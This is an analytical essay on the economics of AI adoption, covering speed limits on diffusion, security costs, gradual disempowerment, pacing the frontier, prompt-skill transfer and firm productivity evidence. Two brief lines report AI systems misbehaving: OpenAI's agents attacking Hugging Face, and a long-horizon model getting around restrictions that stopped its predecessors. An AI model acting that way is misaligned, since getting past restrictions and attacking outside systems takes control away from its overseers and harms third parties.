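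The first half of Collingridge's dilemma, that a technology's effects are hard to predict before it is widely used, supports Gans, even though people often cite the dilemma as a reason for caution. The commission could hardly have foreseen suburbs and traffic jams by waiting. Collingridge wanted society to prefer technologies whose mistakes it could find and correct cheaply, and didn't expect better forecasts to solve the problem. Gans similarly wants governments to fund several designs of AI, so that there are alternatives if the dominant one proves harmful. He cites nuclear power, where military criteria shaped the early choice of reactors and later developers largely kept to it.

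Some harms take both use and time to appear. If AI scribes deskill junior doctors, hospitals will find out only after years of use, and installing scribes in more hospitals won't speed up the doctors' training. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model learning from both use and the passage of time. They recommend an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far a technology may spread by each date. The regulator sets the cap at the level of adoption it would choose if it controlled the technology, given what it knows so far, and revises later caps as evidence comes in. Firms may go more slowly.

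A firm may know more than the regulator and care too little about harm to others. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other rule in their model protects the public better in the worst case than their cap, whatever the firm privately knows and however lopsided its interests are (within a broad class). This is because a firm with a stake in success will usually press against the cap, and if it holds back, it does so because it may soon learn something that makes the wait worthwhile. Of the rules with this guarantee, theirs is also the only one the regulator would still want to keep later.

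The proof doesn't help a regulator who has no idea how harmful the technology might be, because somebody still has to choose the first cap. It does support expanding in stages with time between them. UCHealth introduced its scribe this way, and a regulator could require something similar for riskier uses.

### When better AI is riskier for the user

So far the harm has fallen mostly on society. Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, shows how even a firm that considers only its own profit might use AI less when the AI improves. A more capable system can do more valuable work, but firms often have to give it more data and authority to act, which increases the damage if someone hijacks it.

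Choi's equation for profit, with simpler letters than his, is

profit = (C + R) × A − A²/2 − [A / (A + S)] × L × A × C − S.

The firm chooses how widely to deploy AI, A, and how much to spend on security, S. C is the AI's capability and R is the firm's readiness to use it. The fraction A / (A + S) is the chance of a breach, which rises with deployment and falls with security spending. L is the damage a breach does, which is lower in firms with good internal controls. The term A²/2 is the difficulty of reorganising work, which grows as the firm deploys AI more widely.

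Once the firm has chosen the most profitable level of security spending, its best level of deployment is C + R + 1 − 2√(L × C), as long as L × C is at least 1. The table uses this formula with R = 5.

| Capability | Best deployment with no security risk | With weak controls (L = 4) | With good controls (L = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 9 | 2 | 6 |
| 9 | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| 16 | 21 | 6 | 14 |

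With weak controls, deployment falls until capability reaches 4, because the added security risk outweighs the added productivity, and then rises again. The firm's profit also falls, from 4.5 to 2, so it would do better to keep the weaker model if the supplier still sold it. With good controls, deployment in the table always rises as AI improves.

Choi says that capability doesn't cause damage by itself. If a hospital gives its scribe access only to the notes of the patient in the room, a more capable scribe is no more dangerous in this respect, and the paradox disappears. He cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 74 per cent of organisations gave AI agents more privileges than they needed. That shows loose controls are common but, as he acknowledges, it doesn't show that firms give more access to more capable systems. His model is therefore a good reason to fix access controls before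 upgrading, but it gives little reason to wait for AGI, because weak controls would be more dangerous if firms gave AGI wide authority.

### Losing influence a little at a time

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a danger that neither a security team nor a disaster alarm would catch. It argues that economies and governments serve people partly because employers need workers and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI does this work better and more cheaply, each company or ministry has a sensible reason to replace people, but people as a whole lose bargaining power.

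These losses can reinforce one another. Companies that rely on AI grow richer and can lobby for laws that suit them. A state that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less need to please voters, who then find it harder to change those laws. Culture could shift too, as people get more of their news, art and companionship from machines. The authors think humanity could permanently lose control of its future this way, even if no AI ever deceived anyone or tried to seize power.

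In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, every year without a disaster is a reason to adopt faster. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, that reasoning could be badly misleading, because the harm builds up over many years without a disaster, through steps that each look reasonable. Limits on the speed of adoption would have the same weakness if regulators looked only for accidents.

The argument is much stronger for AI that can do almost any job than for today's AI. A hospital that uses an AI scribe still needs doctors to check its drafts. People who lost their jobs could also still vote for taxes on AI companies or for laws reserving certain jobs for humans. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that voters would keep this power for long once they were no longer needed, but nobody has yet been able to test this. For now, their argument strengthens Forethought's warning about automating the police and the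 army more than it supports slowing AI everywhere.

### Whether use speeds up the race

Some critics would oppose the rapid spread of AI even if today's systems were harmless, because they think it brings AGI closer when no one yet knows how to make AGI safe. OpenAI's 2023 plan for AGI named this risk. These critics argue that revenue from customers attracts investment, which pays for better models, and that each company's success makes its rivals hurry.

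If each of ChatGPT's 100 million paying customers spent only $10 a month, OpenAI would receive $12 billion a year, about twice what it was spending on experiments, according to public estimates in 2025. But OpenAI needs much of that money to serve those customers, as Ilya Sutskever pointed out.

The evidence that adoption drives investment is thinner. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Anthropic has filed a confidential draft for a possible share offering and that Elon Musk's xAI has raised $20 billion to speed up its infrastructure and AI development. Investors probably pay more for a company with many customers, but Sutskever's company has raised billions without any. Slower adoption would therefore reduce investment by an unknown amount without ending it. More investment does buy more computing power for training and experiments,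 which developers have relied on for most of their recent progress.

In the clearest example of rivalry, Google announced its chatbot Bard in February 2023, less than ten weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. This shows that one release can hasten another, though Google had been working on the underlying models for years. Governments also compete for reasons unrelated to sales. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes President Trump's reply to a proposed slowdown, "whoever wins AI wins", a view that a drop in hospital purchases of AI scribes would have been very unlikely to change.

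Developers' own use of AI may affect the race more directly. When AI helps write the code for its successor, it speeds up research even without outside customers, and restricting its use by hospitals and law firms would not change that. The race argument is therefore a serious consideration for a leading developer deciding what to release, but a weak reason to limit ordinary adoption.

### Slowing use or slowing the frontier

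A government could slow diffusion, so that fewer people and organisations use existing models, or slow the frontier, so that developers improve their best models more slowly. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for a slower frontier in *We Must Pace the Frontier*: "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (Amodei, 2026). He wanted work on preventing risks to have time to catch up.

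According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, the co-founder changed his mind because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He proposed that developers give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, and that governments then seek a global agreement. He said pacing development didn't mean halting training.

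None of these steps would require anyone to use existing models less. The evaluators would check that a company kept its safety promises when deploying its models, but wouldn't limit how many customers it had. Amodei also called current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well. He thought studying them for even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong.

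Elon Musk publicly agreed with Amodei, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research was unlikely to slow and suggested companies could withhold new capabilities from the public instead. This would protect people from misuse of the newest models. It would also widen the gap between the most advanced models and those outsiders had seen, leaving governments less prepared for what came next.

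Using existing models widely while building new ones more slowly is a coherent policy, and much of the research above supports it. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, a technology that improves more slowly should eventually spread faster. Firms like Choi's would have time to tighten their controls before the next model arrived. Buyers would have less reason to delay a purchase for fear that it would soon be out of date, which was Rosenberg's worry. Society would get more of the long experience that is valuable in Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, because people would use the same AI systems for years instead of months.

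The policy would still leave some problems unsolved. Today's models can harm skills and jobs even if they never improve. Developers can also make an existing model more powerful by giving it better tools or running hundreds of copies together, so a limit on new models alone might not contain the risk. Sales would also keep funding the race, so the limit would have to hold even when breaking it was profitable. Amodei has an interest in the policy, since Anthropic sells existing models and would remain among the leading developers if everyone slowed down together.

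A binding speed limit would probably need government involvement. Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination between companies would be legally difficult without government support. Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for AI legislation. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI had each promised to admit outside evaluators. Neither promise set a speed limit, though the evaluators could report whether a company was keeping to one.

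## Does what people learn on one model carry over to the next?

The case for starting early depends on how much of what people learn carries over from one AI model to the next. Nadella tells companies that their expertise can outlast any particular model, and Tewari assumes in his equations that a firm keeps all the skill it gains from a pilot. If the firm lost half of that skill, the pilot in his main example would no longer be worth its cost.

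### Experts who stop switching

In *Learning by Doing and the Choice of Technology* (1996), the economists Jovanovic and Nyarko describe someone who gets better at a technology by using it and can switch to a more productive one. Switching destroys part of the expertise, and a bigger leap destroys more. A person can be so good at the old technology that switching never seems worthwhile. Someone less skilled has little to lose, keeps switching and can eventually overtake the expert.

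Karp and Lee (2000), in *Learning-by-Doing and the Choice of Technology*, restate the equations and extend them. Each technology has a best setting that the user doesn't know. The user guesses, sees how well the guess worked and guesses better next time. The expected benefit in each period is

benefit = γⁿ × (1 − v − s).

Here n is the generation of the technology, counting from 0, and γ is how many times as productive each generation is as the last. The user's uncertainty about the best setting is v, which shrinks with practice, while s is random variation that no practice can remove. A user who moves up one generation starts there with uncertainty of

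α × v + e,

where α × v is what remains of the old uncertainty and e is what the new technology adds.

Suppose each generation is 1.5 times as productive as the last, s is 0.3, α is 0.5 and e is 0.25. An expert starts with uncertainty of 0.05 and a newcomer with 0.3. Each can move up one generation per period.

| Period | Expert who stays | Expert who moves up each time | Newcomer who moves up each time |
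|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 1.26 | 1.25 |

An expert who thinks only about the current period would get 0.65 by staying and 0.64 by moving up, so they stay every time. A newcomer would get only 0.40 by staying, so they move up and are ahead of the expert by the second period.

The newcomer overtakes the expert only because the expert doesn't switch models. An expert who switches to each new model stays ahead, though the lead shrinks from 0.19 to 0.03 and then to less than 0.01.

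Karp and Lee also consider users who care about the future, as Jovanovic and Nyarko did in a 1994 working paper. Overtaking can still happen if users give later benefits only a little weight, but not if they are patient enough. In the example, the expert would give up about 0.01 now to gain 0.19 in the next period, so even a fairly impatient expert should switch.

Another of Karp and Lee's results supports waiting. In their model, users can skip any number of generations. With the values above, a user's uncertainty approaches 0.5 as the leap gets longer, and the benefit is positive whenever uncertainty is below 0.7. Someone who had lost all their old expertise would therefore still gain from the newest technology, and the best choice is the longest leap available. This is more like a chatbot, which a complete beginner can use on the first day, than a hospital's records system.

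A hospital that has spent a year teaching its staff to catch one AI scribe's mistakes could, like the expert, turn down a better scribe. But AI users often can't keep using an old model for long, because developers eventually withdraw it. The main question for an early adopter is therefore how quickly its lead over later adopters fades.

### A lead that fades

This depends largely on transfer between models. Some invented figures, which come from simple arithmetic and not from any study, show how much it matters. Suppose an organisation gains one unit of know-how from each generation of models it uses, and keeps a share t of its existing stock at each change:

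new stock = t × old stock + 1.

After five generations, the organisation has 1.94 units if t is 0.5 and 4.10 if t is 0.9. A rival then starts from nothing and learns at the same rate. After five more generations, the organisation's lead has shrunk to 0.06 units (3 per cent of the original lead) if t is 0.5 and to 2.42 units (59 per cent) if t is 0.9.

The lead shrinks in both cases because the two organisations learn equally fast and the early starter loses more know-how at each change. For a lead to grow, existing know-how must also help people learn new things, as Cohen and Levinthal thought it did. If each unit of know-how an organisation already has adds g units to what it learns from the next generation, the lead is multiplied by t + g at each change. It grows only if g is greater than 1 − t, the share lost.

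With t at 0.9 and g at 0.15, the early starter is 5.53 units ahead when the rival begins and 7.05 ahead five generations later. With t at 0.5 and the same g, the lead shrinks from 2.53 to 0.29 over five generations. Claims that early adopters will keep extending their lead therefore need evidence that know-how both lasts and speeds up learning.

These figures are in model generations, not years. If developers released new models half as often, as they might under Amodei's proposal, an early lead would last twice as long.

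### Old prompts on a better model

Researchers have come closest to measuring transfer for prompts, the written instructions people give a model. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2025), 1,893 people tried to recreate a picture by describing it to an image generator. Each was randomly assigned DALL-E 2, DALL-E 3, or a version of DALL-E 3 in which GPT-4 rewrote people's prompts without telling them. They had 25 minutes to make at least ten attempts, and the best fifth earned a bonus worth twice their basic pay.

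People using DALL-E 3 produced modestly closer matches than people using DALL-E 2, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. They also wrote prompts that were 24 per cent longer, and the gap in length widened as they went on. To find out how much the change in prompts mattered, the researchers ran the DALL-E 2 users' prompts through DALL-E 3, which produced 51 per cent of the full improvement. That share was due to the better model alone, and the other 49 per cent came from people changing their prompts to suit it. When the researchers ran the DALL-E 3 users' prompts through DALL-E 2, they found no clear gain, so the extra description helped only if the model could follow it.

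An organisation that kept its old prompts would have missed about half of the benefit of the upgrade. Having GPT-4 rewrite the prompts automatically was a poor substitute for adapting them. It erased 58 per cent of DALL-E 3's advantage (margin of error 40 to 76 per cent), because GPT-4 often added details or subtly changed what people had asked for. These changes are a serious fault when the aim is to copy a picture exactly, but they might matter much less to someone who just wants an attractive illustration.

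The experiment measured how well old prompts carry over to a new model. Nobody in it practised on DALL-E 2 and then moved to DALL-E 3, so it doesn't show that experienced users lose half their skill when the model changes. The people who adapted to DALL-E 3 weren't expert prompt writers, and they typically spent about 22 minutes on the whole task. This gives some support to both sides, since organisations do have to adapt to each new model, but a latecomer may be able to do so in one sitting.

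The researchers ran the experiment in December 2023 and tested only one upgrade, between two image generators that are now very old. Newer models may be better at working out what people mean, which would make adaptation less important. But they may also have more capabilities that people have to discover for themselves.

### Six months of practice

Anthropic's study of learning curves comes closer to measuring what experienced people keep. It found that experienced Claude users had a 4-point advantage in successful conversations. The advantage was about 5 points before any adjustments, and about 3 when the researchers compared people doing the same narrowly defined tasks.

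The difference between 5 and 3 points suggests that experienced users did better partly because they brought tasks that suited Claude. They may have learnt to choose such tasks, in which case the 3-point figure leaves out part of the benefit of practice.

But the advantage could still come entirely from who the early users were and which of them stayed. Claude judged success, and it may also have given experienced users credit for writing clearly even when they got no more out of the answer. Anthropic hopes to separate these explanations better over time. Following the same people through several changes of model would be the most convincing way to do this.

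The comparison also has only two groups, so it can't show whether two years of practice are better than six months. If they aren't, know-how levels off quickly, as it does in the arithmetic when t is 0.5, and people who start late will soon catch up.

### Prompt tricks

An average figure for transfer would conceal large differences between kinds of learning. Tricks of wording seem to expire fastest.

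*Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig, 2026) tested the same prompting techniques on older and newer models from three families, using 195 programming tasks, each with tests that check whether the code works. Adding two worked examples to the prompt helped the newer GPT-4o much less than GPT-3.5 Turbo. The number of tasks solved rose from 82 to about 90 with GPT-3.5 Turbo, but only from 83 to 85 with GPT-4o.

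A longer prompt that also showed examples of bad reasoning carried over better, raising GPT-4o's score from 83 to 90, a slightly larger gain than on the older model. Among the open Qwen models, the longer prompt lowered Qwen2's score from 72 to 68 but raised the newer Qwen2.5's from 73 to 77. So a technique can become less useful, keep working or even start to work with the next model, and people have to test it to find out which.

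These differences are small. With the plainest prompt, Qwen2.5 solved 69 tasks in one run and 75 in another, and Rudyk and colleagues didn't test whether chance could explain the changes. The models are also old, because the researchers wanted ones that had finished training before the tasks became public and so were less likely to have seen the answers.

An old prompting trick can also do harm. Khan (2025), in *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore*, wrote a strict prompt for school maths problems that told the model to use only the numbers given and no outside common sense. In one problem, Christina has invited 16 friends and needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest, because a quarter of guests won't come. When simply asked to think step by step, GPT-4o allowed for the absent guests twice and got nine bags. With the strict prompt, it got the correct answer of 12.

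GPT-4o solved 97 of 100 problems with the strict prompt and 93 with the ordinary one. GPT-5 did worse with the strict prompt, solving 94.0 per cent of 1,317 problems, compared with 96.4 per cent with the ordinary one. Khan thinks the strict prompt's rules made GPT-5 read the questions too literally. The evidence is weak, since Khan ran each problem only once and the GPT-4o scores differ by only four problems. The paper also gives its GPT-5 model a date about ten months before OpenAI released GPT-5, so someone should repeat the test.

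Other tests also suggest that older advice is losing its value. *Prompting Science Report 2* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) tested the well-known advice to tell a model to think step by step. With reasoning models, which already work through a problem before they answer, it gave only marginal benefits and made them take 20 to 80 per cent longer. The same group later studied prompts that tell a model to act as an expert. "When LLMs first came out people assumed personas would really help", Meincke told Penn Today, the University of Pennsylvania's news service, but he said personas mattered less now.

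Whether a prompt works depends on more than the model's age. *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that step-by-step prompts helped GPT-5-Thinking with a planning task but made GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro worse. A hospital that changed suppliers could therefore find that its prompting techniques no longer helped, even if the new model were no better than the old one.

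New prompting tricks also replace old ones. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025), a guide for life scientists since updated with advice on 2026 models, recommends telling models such as Claude Opus 4.6 to "think hard". It reports that this gave more consistent results than letting the model decide how much effort to make.

A trick that soon stops working can still be worth learning. If it takes an hour to learn and saves an hour a week, it makes up for the learning time long before the next model arrives. But such tricks are a poor basis for a two-year training programme.

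### Software built around a model

Developers call the software that surrounds a model its harness. It includes standing instructions, connections to other programs, and rules for when to retry or stop. Some of it exists only to handle mistakes that a particular model makes.

*Hidden Technical Debt of AI Systems* (2026) predicts that almost all of this software will "dissolve into the next generation of models", and that teams that treat it as permanent will spend a year removing it. Some companies have already removed much of theirs. According to *harness engineering build more or less*, the developers of the AI agent Manus rewrote it five times in six months and got the biggest gains from removing structure. Vercel, which makes web development software, removed 80 per cent of its agent's tools and got better results.

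But the same post reports that LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, improved its agent's score on a programming test by 13.7 points without changing the model. *Agent Harness Engineering* (2026) recommends that whenever an agent makes a mistake, developers change the software so that the mistake can't happen again. These accounts are compatible, because a good harness can help a lot this year and be an obstacle next year, and a team that adds a fix for every mistake will have more to remove. The reports about Manus, Vercel and LangChain are second-hand, though, and none shows what would have happened if the company had waited.

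*The Scaffolding Audit* (2026) suggests a simple way to limit the waste. Developers would label each workaround with the weakness it makes up for and the model version in which they saw that weakness. For example, a label might record that GPT-4 Turbo dropped the last items from long lists in March 2024. When a new model arrives, the team can check whether it still has the weakness and delete the workaround if it doesn't.

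Some of a harness would be useful even with a perfect model. A hospital would still need rules about which records a scribe may open and who has to approve a note, because these depend on the law and the hospital's own staff. Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, similarly expects what remains to be "a harness for human attention rather than for the model".

Developers' skill at writing this software may not stay useful either. *Meta-Harness* describes an experiment in which an AI agent, Claude Code, looked through the results of earlier attempts, worked out what had gone wrong and rewrote the harness. Its versions beat the best handmade ones at classifying text, solving maths problems and programming. A computer can score the results of all these tasks, but somebody still had to decide what counted as a good result.

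### Tests, data and processes

An organisation's own tests should outlast the software they help to improve, because they describe the job rather than the model. For example, a hospital might keep a hundred recorded visits, with notes that its doctors consider correct. It can use these to compare new AI scribes and to find out which prompts and workarounds have stopped helping.

Published scores are a poor guide to the results other users will get. *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) found that small changes to the prompt or scoring method could dramatically change the same model's results. When Rudyk and colleagues repeated part of an earlier study on the same 195 tasks, GPT-4o's success rate was on average 6.5 percentage points lower than originally reported. That gap is larger than many of the improvements people hope to get from better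 prompts.

Tests do need upkeep. Khan's first scoring program took the last number in each answer, so it would have read "160 minutes (2 hours and 40 minutes)" as 40. The program misread about 15 per cent of answers until Khan fixed it. The hospital also needs harder test visits if every new scribe handles all hundred perfectly. If it publishes the visits, developers may train their models on the answers.

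Clean data should also stay useful when models change, although the evidence is mostly indirect. A patient's allergy list is equally accurate whichever model reads it. Work on the format of records is less likely to last. An organisation that split long documents into short pieces for models that could read only a few pages at once may have to rejoin them for models that can read hundreds. Better models might also do much of the cleaning, so a hospital could save money by leaving some of it until later, though it would still need people who know which of two conflicting records is right.

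Redesigned processes vary in the same way. If a hospital abolishes a form that nobody reads, it keeps the benefit whatever software it uses. If it has nurses check every drug name because one scribe misspells them, the check could waste time with the next scribe and distract the nurses from any new mistakes it makes. The factory owners who connected electric motors to their old shafts had a similar problem, because their layout suited a halfway stage that soon passed. Jahani and colleagues similarly suggest that people who tune their habits too closely to one model may find it harder to adapt to the next.

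### Knowing what to hand over

People who use AI a lot also learn when to trust it with a task and when to stay involved. In Anthropic's 2026 data, people who had used Claude for at least six months were more likely to work through a task with it in several steps, and much less likely to give it an instruction and leave it to finish. An earlier Anthropic report had suggested that experienced users might instead hand over whole tasks more often.

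Users also seem to choose between models sensibly. Paying users of Claude's website used Opus, Anthropic's most capable and expensive class of model at the time, for 55 per cent of computing and mathematical tasks but only 45 per cent of educational ones. Among software companies and others who connect to Claude through their own programs, the choice of model depended about twice as strongly on the value of the task. This skill should outlast any particular version, since there will probably always be a choice between a cheaper model and a better one.

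Judgement about what to delegate carries over only in part. The habit of checking important work before relying on it will be useful with any model. But knowing exactly what a model can't do goes out of date as soon as a new one can do it. Someone who learnt in 2024 never to give AI more than an hour's work might now be checking far too often, much like Jovanovic and Nyarko's expert who won't switch.

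Checking too little is more dangerous, as OpenAI found when its long-horizon model got around restrictions that had stopped its predecessors. Experience with several models is probably a better guide to the next one than long experience with a single model, because it also teaches people how much can change between releases.

### Whether better models make skill worth more

Even if skill survives a change of model, it may be worth more or less afterwards. This is the deepest disagreement about early learning. Better AI makes skill more valuable in Tewari's equations, but Jahani and colleagues use equations with the opposite result. When users put in as much effort as is worthwhile, the quality of their work is

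quality = 1 − k / (M × s),

where M is the model's capability, s is the user's skill and k is the cost of effort. Quality can never be higher than 1, which means a perfect result.

The table compares a skilled user (s = 1) with an unskilled one (s = 0.5) when the model's capability doubles from 0.5 to 1 and effort costs 0.1. In the second pair of rows, the benefit is M × s, as it would be in Tewari's approach.

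| Type of work | User | Older model | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A perfect result is possible | Skilled | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| | Unskilled | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| The benefit has no upper limit | Skilled | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| | Unskilled | 0.25 | 0.50 |

In the first type of work, the gap between the two users falls from 0.20 to 0.10, because the skilled user was already close to perfect. In the second, the gap doubles from 0.25 to 0.50.

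The image experiment belongs to the first type, since nobody can do better than an exact copy. As the equation predicts, DALL-E 3 helped the weaker participants more and narrowed the gap. With the values in the table, the equations imply that the skilled user should put less effort into prompts for the better model, but people using DALL-E 3 wrote longer prompts. They seem to have noticed that it could follow more detailed instructions and given it more to do.

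People can do the same on a larger scale by attempting harder work. Anthropic found that the education needed to understand a person's prompts rose by almost a year for each additional year since they signed up. If practice caused this, users were moving on to tasks with more room for improvement, and their skill could stay valuable as models got better. The increase may instead be another sign that early users were more educated. Anthropic worries that early users with highly skilled work will gain more from AI than later users, which could widen inequality in the labour market.

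In a hospital, whether learning carries over to the next model probably depends on the job. An accurate note leaves little to improve, so once AI scribes are good enough, practice with them should be almost worthless. There is no obvious limit to how well a clinic can be reorganised around accurate notes, so the people who understand the clinic best may gain the most from a better model. Prompt writing looks more like note-taking, although GPT-4's unhelpful rewriting shows that a model can replace people's wording before it can identify what they want.

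The hospital could measure this when its supplier next changes the model. It could take drafts that the old and new models produced from the same hundred visits, and ask clinicians who have used the scribe for a year, and similar clinicians who haven't, to correct them. Suppose the experienced clinicians catch 20 percentage points more of the errors in the old model's drafts than the others do. If they catch 18 points more in the new model's drafts, nearly all of their advantage has carried over. If they catch only 2 points more, clinicians who start with the new model will have missed very little. If they catch 25 points more, their experience helps more with the new model than it did with the old one.

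## Do early adopters gain, and do they keep their lead?

Clinicians who keep their skill when the model changes don't necessarily make their hospital more productive. The minutes they save may go into longer notes, and a hospital that buys an AI scribe two years later may soon catch up. Economists have to follow whole organisations for years to find out whether starting early helps. So far they have mostly compared firms that use AI with firms that don't, which provides some evidence about the gains but very little about whether early adopters stay ahead.

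### American factories before ChatGPT

The most detailed evidence comes from manufacturing. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses Census Bureau surveys to look for the dip and recovery that the productivity J-curve predicts. The AI it studies is older than today's general-purpose models and includes cameras that check products for faults, guided vehicles, and software that predicts when a machine will need repair. In 2021 only about 23 per cent of plants used any of it.

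Researchers scored about 28,500 plants by how much AI each one used. Their results show the differences associated with a score one standard deviation higher, a measure of how much plants typically differ.

Plants with more AI were 1.3 per cent less productive after adjusting for size, industry, management, education, age and equipment. Before any adjustment, plants with one standard deviation more AI had about 10 per cent more value added, which is sales minus the cost of materials and services. These plants also tended to be larger and in different industries, and the advantage disappeared after adjusting for those two differences.

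Other differences between the plants might still have distorted the result, so the researchers used an instrumental variable, something that makes a plant more likely to use AI but shouldn't affect its productivity in any other way. The survey had asked plant managers what had prevented or delayed their use of AI. About 12 per cent named a lack of AI expertise, and the other plants used slightly more AI. McElheran and colleagues argue that this difference had little to do with how well the plants ran otherwise, because few firms would have hired their plant managers for their knowledge of AI.

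Plants without the obstacle scored 0.083 standard deviations higher on AI use. Their value added, for a given number of workers, was 0.064 lower on a logarithmic scale, or roughly 6 per cent. If AI caused the whole difference, then

effect of one standard deviation more AI = −0.064 / 0.083 = −0.77,

which is a fall of about 54 per cent. When the researchers also took equipment into account, productivity fell by 44 per cent. The plant's profits fell by about $11 million, as much as the average plant earned.

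These losses are estimated by dividing one small difference by another, so a small error in either can change them a lot. For example, a manager who overrates the plant's expertise might also run it badly. If something like this caused half of the 6 per cent gap, the estimated fall would shrink from 54 to 32 per cent. McElheran and colleagues tested for this kind of problem in workshops that make small custom batches and in firms with only one plant. There, managers who saw no lack of expertise didn't use more AI. Their plants weren't significantly less productive either, which fits the assumption that the instrument affects productivity only through AI.

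The large estimate also applies to only about 3 per cent of plants, those that would have made heavy use of AI if expertise was no obstacle but not otherwise. These plants were less digitised than average and less likely to share a site with the firm's headquarters, so they may have been poorly prepared. The researchers don't think other adopters lost nearly as much. When they compared the same firms in 2012 and 2017, those that had taken up more AI became about 2 per cent less productive. That is probably a better estimate for an ordinary firm. An earlier draft also found a loss, but its instrumental-variable estimate was even larger, around 60 percentage points according to MIT Sloan's *The ‘productivity paradox’ of AI adoption in manufacturing firms*.

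At least part of the loss was real, rather than the accounting error behind the theoretical J-curve. McElheran and colleagues found that plants with more AI accumulated half-finished goods, bought robots and cut staff, which suggests the new systems disrupted production.

The dip isn't universal, though. The Dais' *Waiting for Takeoff* looked at Canadian firms that adopted AI in 2020 and 2021 and found no significant relationship between adoption and productivity one to two years later.

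### Old firms and new ones

The American losses were concentrated in older firms. The table shows the effect of one standard deviation more AI for firms of different ages, calculated from McElheran and colleagues' equations. Productivity here means value added after accounting for workers and equipment.

| Age of firm | Change in productivity, 2012–2017 | Extra sales growth, 2017–2021 |
|---|---|---|
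| 5 years | +3.0% | +1.9% |
| 13 years | 0.0% | +1.0% |
| 25 years | −2.0% | +0.4% |
| 50 years | −4.0% | −0.2% |

On these figures, a young firm had no dip, while a 50-year-old firm had one and did not recover. A smooth curve fitted to 55,000 firms is only a rough guide to the very young and the very old, but it suggests that the familiar J-curve is partly an average of firms with quite different experiences.

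Older plants seem to have lost some good management practices when they adopted AI. They were less likely to have workers review performance figures or to make sure that everyone knew the production targets. McElheran and colleagues attribute about half of the older plants' losses to this. The figure is approximate because it combines their own results with an experiment on management in Indian factories. The April 2025 version of *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* had put the share at about a third. A hospital could make a similar mistake if it bought an AI scribe and stopped its monthly review of errors in patients' notes.

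Because the dip hurt older firms most, AI gave newcomers a chance to get ahead. If it had hurt all firms equally, large established ones could have recovered first and used their scale to keep newcomers out.

### Firms that didn't survive

Firms with one standard deviation more AI in 2017 had 0.8 per cent more employment growth by 2021 than other firms, 0.5 per cent more sales growth and 0.3 per cent more growth in sales per worker. Between 2012 and 2017, however, more AI was associated with a 2.6 per cent fall in sales, after allowing for workers and equipment. The two sales figures aren't strictly comparable, but they give little reason to think that the average early adopter had made up its losses by 2021. McElheran and colleagues say they can't tell when the returns turn positive.

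Even this modest growth figure may be too high, because it covers only firms that were still operating in 2021. Suppose 100 firms adopt AI early and 100 don't, and each starts with sales of 100. Over four years, ten adopters and four non-adopters close. Sales grow by 5 per cent at each surviving adopter and by 2 per cent at each surviving non-adopter. Adopters grew faster among the survivors, but the original 100 adopters now have total sales of 9,450, compared with 9,792 for the original 100 non-adopters.

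These numbers are invented, and early adopters may not have closed more often. But McElheran and colleagues say their longer-term results probably still have some upward bias. A firm deciding whether to adopt AI needs to know how likely adopters are to close as well as how much the survivors grow, particularly if a fall in profits would worry its bank.

### Firms that hired AI staff

More recent data show clearer gains. *Canaries in the Gold Mine* (Babina, He and Jiang, 2026) measures firms' investment in AI by how many of their staff had AI skills. Firms that invested more had faster productivity growth in recent years, but not in the decade before.

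Long (2026) reports in *Fact of the Week* that when a firm's share of AI staff grew by one standard deviation more, its total factor productivity grew by 7.5 percentage points more between 2018 and 2024, and its sales per worker by 6.2 points more, or roughly one point a year for each. The firms were American public companies, and the gains built up gradually over several years, according to Babina in *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact*.

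Babina and her co-authors trace the gains to organisation capital, which is lasting knowledge of how to run a particular firm. An engineer builds it, for example, by turning an insurer's unwritten rules for handling claims into a system everyone can use. Using job descriptions, Babina and her co-authors classified 58 per cent of AI jobs as building organisation capital, compared with 31 per cent of other jobs. This fits Nadella's advice to turn a company's judgment into systems that outlast any one model, although nobody has shown that these systems did so.

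It is less clear that AI caused the gains. Babina and colleagues describe AI investment as "associated with" productivity growth, then conclude that it "generates" that growth. According to Long, acquisitions, offshoring, industry shocks, the pandemic and earlier productivity trends don't explain the result. The check on earlier trends is valuable because it means the firms weren't just continuing to pull ahead. But a new chief executive might hire AI engineers and close the weakest divisions in the same year, and none of these checks would separate the effects of the two decisions.

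In an earlier study, *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation*, Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2024) dealt with this problem more directly. Some firms could hire AI staff more easily, whatever their own plans, because they already had access to graduates of universities that turned out to be strong in AI. The researchers used that difference to study how AI investment affects growth, and found that firms that invested more grew faster in sales and employment. Acharya, Shao and Xu also find higher productivity and market value among adopters.

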